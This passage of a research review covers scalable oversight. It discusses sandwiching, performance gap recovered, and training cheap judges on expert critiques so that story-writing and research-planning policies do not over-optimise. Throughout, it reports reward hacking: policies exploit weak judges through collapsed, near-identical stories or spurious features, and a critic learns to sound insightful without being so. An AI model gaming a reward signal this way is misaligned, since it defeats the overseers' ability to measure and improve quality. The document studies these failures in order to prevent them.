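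Even setting up the sandwich can be difficult. Bowman and colleagues gave five people five minutes per question about stories of some 5,000 words, expecting them all to do worse than the model. One beat the model, getting 89 percent right without help, against 49 percent for the other four. The researchers left that person out of the results.

A commenter on Cotra's post objected that sandwiching does not suit moral questions, because people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken, so the less able group has no reason to adopt the more able group's verdicts. Another commenter replied that such disagreements matter little for safety, since a system aligned with one randomly chosen person would avoid most of the danger. The reply applies less well to fiction, where choosing whose taste to follow is a large part of the problem. The 2026 experiment avoids this choice by using only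 one expert.

### Performance gap recovered

The results use a measure from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the measure, called performance gap recovered (PGR), as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak supervisor's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's performance when trained on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its performance when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when Burns and colleagues trained it on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

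In the story experiment, the gap is the 39 points by which the policy's average score rose after training with Opus as the judge of every story. If the policy had started at 30, for example, it would have reached 69. If training with a cheaper judge had instead brought it to 50, that would have recovered (50 − 30)/39, or 51 percent of the gap.

The term "ceiling" overstates how secure the upper end is. When the researchers continued training on Opus's scores, the policy's stories collapsed into a few similar ones. The training had no KL penalty to counteract this. Opus also scored each story separately, so a policy might recover the whole gap and still write very similar stories.

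### The training loop

1. The policy trains on the cheap judge's scores.
2. Training stops when the expert's scores begin to fall, which is the sign of over-optimisation.
3. The expert criticises a fresh batch of the policy's stories.
4. The judge learns from this criticism, and training resumes.

The fresh batch matters because a policy develops new faults as it trains, and criticism of its earlier stories cannot cover them. In the runs where the researchers fine-tuned the judge, they updated it every 500 or 800 training steps.

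They tried two main ways of teaching the cheap judge. In the first, a language model read stories along with the expert's and the judge's assessments, looked for what the judge had missed, and wrote a new rubric. Its instructions stressed differences between stories, because the training algorithm resembled GRPO, which uses only those differences. In the second, they fine-tuned the judge to write the expert's critique, reasoning and score.

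| Source of the reward | Share of the gap recovered | Points gained | Expert samples, compared with Opus judging every story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus judges every story | 100% | 39 | The same |
| Cheap judge alone | 8% | about 3 | None |
| Cheap judge with rubrics | up to 35% | up to 14 | About 50 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on criticism | about 80% | about 31 | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on more criticism | 100% | 39 | 3 times fewer |

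Fine-tuning still required thousands of criticised stories. The smallest schedule began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000. With two updates, the totals are 6,000 and 40,000, which is consistent with the savings in the table if Opus judged about 120,000 stories in the direct run. A person who took 15 minutes to read and criticise each story would need about 1,500 hours for 6,000 stories, or most of a working year, and about 15 years for 120,000.

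Fine-tuning the judge on too little criticism made it agree with Opus less than it had before fine-tuning. Agreement rose above its starting level only with more examples. The researchers recommend starting with thousands of examples. An editor who could criticise only a few hundred stories would probably do better to help write a rubric.

### Criticism compared with bare scores

The researchers also trained a judge to predict only Opus's numerical score, using as many stories as in the largest schedule. The policy over-optimised against this judge within 200 steps of every update. Each update sharply raised the judge's agreement with Opus on the policy's current stories, but it dropped again within a few hundred steps. The judge trained on full criticism stayed accurate for much longer.

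A likely reason is that a critique identifies the fault in a story, while a judge trained only on scores has to infer it. If Opus gives a story 45 because the ending contradicts the opening, and several other stories with bad endings happen to be set at sea, the judge may learn to give lower scores to stories set at sea. The policy can then raise its score by changing the setting instead of fixing the ending.

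The judge trained on criticism also wrote a critique before scoring each new story, whereas the other judge gave a score immediately. Some of the first judge's advantage may therefore come from reasoning about each story rather than from its training on criticism. Judges that reasoned also lasted longer in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Another variant suggests that the expert's scores are not needed. The cheap judge assessed stories after reading Opus's comments on them. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the comments, then trained the judge to produce the remaining assessments without seeing the comments. It closed about 80 percent of the gap, whether or not the comments had included Opus's score. Not needing scores would help with human experts, because Ziegler and colleagues had found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

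In *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an earlier method that used criticism more directly, a model revises its output to follow written feedback and then learns to imitate the revision. Each criticism improves only the text it refers to, until the model generalises from many revisions. A judge trained on the same criticism can apply it to every new story in the training run.

### Why over-optimisation was hard to reverse

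Updating the judge did not always correct a policy that had already gone wrong. With the smaller schedules, training became unstable in the later rounds, and the researchers think this is the main reason those runs recovered less.

They also restarted training from the original policy, using judges from different rounds. The policy recovered the full gap with the judge from the second or third round, but not with the judge from the first, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories. All three judges agreed with Opus about equally well on stories close to the untrained policy's, and the later two did better only after several hundred steps, presumably because they had seen criticism of faults that appear only with training. Wolf and colleagues likewise found it safer to restart each round from the original policy.

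The training algorithm may be one reason the damage lasts. If all eight stories in a group are overwrought in the same way, a corrected judge marks them all down equally, and no story gains an advantage from plainer writing. Training can favour a plainer story only if the policy occasionally writes one, and a badly over-optimised policy may never do so.

### Predicting how long a judge will last

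It would save many expert scores if developers could tell in advance which judge a policy will over-optimise against. The researchers derived an estimate from the way training works. If each step changes a story's probability in proportion to its advantage under the cheap judge, then

change in the average expert score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × cheap judge's advantage)

where η is the size of the step. The average is positive when the stories that the cheap judge favours within each group are also those that the expert scores higher. The researchers therefore measured the correlation between the two judges' scores within each prompt.

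Suppose Opus gives four stories for one prompt 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the cheap judge gives them 50, 60, 55 and 75. The correlation is 0.84, even though the judges rank the two middle stories in opposite order. Comparing stories across prompts can give a misleading correlation. If both judges score all mysteries high and all romances low, their scores will correlate even if they disagree about which mystery is best, and only agreement about which mystery is best helps in training.

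The correlation was useful for choosing between judges made in the same way, since those that agreed more with Opus generally produced better policies. It also fell during training, and tended to fall faster when the judge was easier to exploit. But it was a poor warning of decline, because in later rounds Opus's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The estimate almost always predicted improvement, even when quality was dropping.

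The researchers suggest that a story improves gradually, but incoherence, invented details or excessive length can ruin it suddenly, which an estimate based on small steps would not capture. Measuring the correlation cleanly took about a thousand expert scores, which is expensive if the expert is a person. Each method had only one or two runs, and runs with identical data sometimes differed noticeably.

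### The same method on research plans

In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Each plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly and short enough for one researcher to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert and was told to give a score of 50 to a plan that a typical alignment researcher might write.

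Judges fine-tuned on criticism recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer expert samples. Rubrics and examples recovered up to 35 percent with 30 times fewer, but the cheap judge generally did at least as well without them. That judge was much stronger than the one in the story task, so a list of criteria probably had less to teach it. Over-optimisation came more suddenly, and further updates often didn't raise the judge's agreement with Opus again.

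Opus scored the plans without seeing results, as Si and colleagues' first reviewers had. Recovering the whole gap therefore means that Opus scored these plans as highly as those it had rewarded directly, but it doesn't show whether the experiments would have worked.

### Recovering a model's taste

The story results have a similar limit, because every percentage is calculated as if Opus's scores were correct. Suppose Opus overrates stories that end with a quiet image. A policy trained directly on its scores will learn to write such endings, and the extra points will count towards the 39. A cheap judge that copies this preference will recover more of the gap than one that scores the endings fairly, even if the fairer judge leads to better stories.

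It is uncertain how closely Opus's taste matches people's. Even the judge that Li and colleagues trained on screenwriters' preferences disagreed with the screenwriters in about a third of comparisons. Opus had instructions to mark down overwrought writing and explicit philosophising, and the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study disliked similar faults. But Opus may not recognise these faults.

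The researchers acknowledge that a model simplifies an expert's preferences. During 1,500 hours of criticism, a human editor would tire, change their mind and sometimes fail to explain why a story doesn't work. Opus could also write long critiques in a form that another language model learns from easily. A human editor's criticism might therefore teach a judge less per story, so the savings in expert time have not been shown with human editors.

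Comparing criticism with bare scores requires only an expert whose preferences are consistent and complicated enough to be hard to guess from the scores, so it matters less whether Opus has good taste. An editor who can explain a judgment should meet that condition at least as well as Opus, although only an experiment with editors could confirm it.

### Models that learn to criticise stories

Developers may also want models that write better criticism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three small open models to do this. They wanted feedback that identified a story's most serious problem (priority), applied only to that story (specificity), and would improve the story if the writer followed it (actionability).

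They started with 1,920 pieces of machine-written feedback that people had already rated on these three qualities. For each quality, they trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then rewarded the critic with the average of the three predictions. They also trained separate critics on each quality alone. Five people with experience in writing or editing then rated 600 pieces of feedback, including some from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from 1 to 5.

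| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three qualities | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training improved the feedback, but the reward models' scores overstated part of the improvement. The predicted priority score of the critic trained on all three qualities rose from about 0.67 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three collections of stories, while people's ratings of priority rose by only 0.01. The critic may have learned to sound as if it had found the most serious problem. People's ratings still had room to rise, since they rated the version trained on actionability alone higher on priority than the one rewarded for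 priority.

This evidence is limited to short stories and fairly inconsistent raters. Average story length ranged from 62 to 735 words across the collections, and the reward models had learned only from feedback on the collection with the shortest stories. Agreement among the five raters was low (0.31 on a measure similar to kappa). The reward also had no separate check on accuracy, so a critic could earn a high score for a clear, practical suggestion about a problem the story did not have. Stahl and colleagues found that very low ratings were rare, but accept that this does not replace an accuracy check.

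They did not test whether the feedback improved stories, since no writer or model revised a story in response. When the five raters scored actionability, they were only predicting what a revision would achieve. The earlier projects they discuss did reward feedback for its effect on revisions, but relied on simulated students. The experiment with Opus shows that a judge taught by criticism can lead to stories that the critic likes better. It did not compare a good critic with a poor one, so it cannot show how much the quality of the criticism matters.
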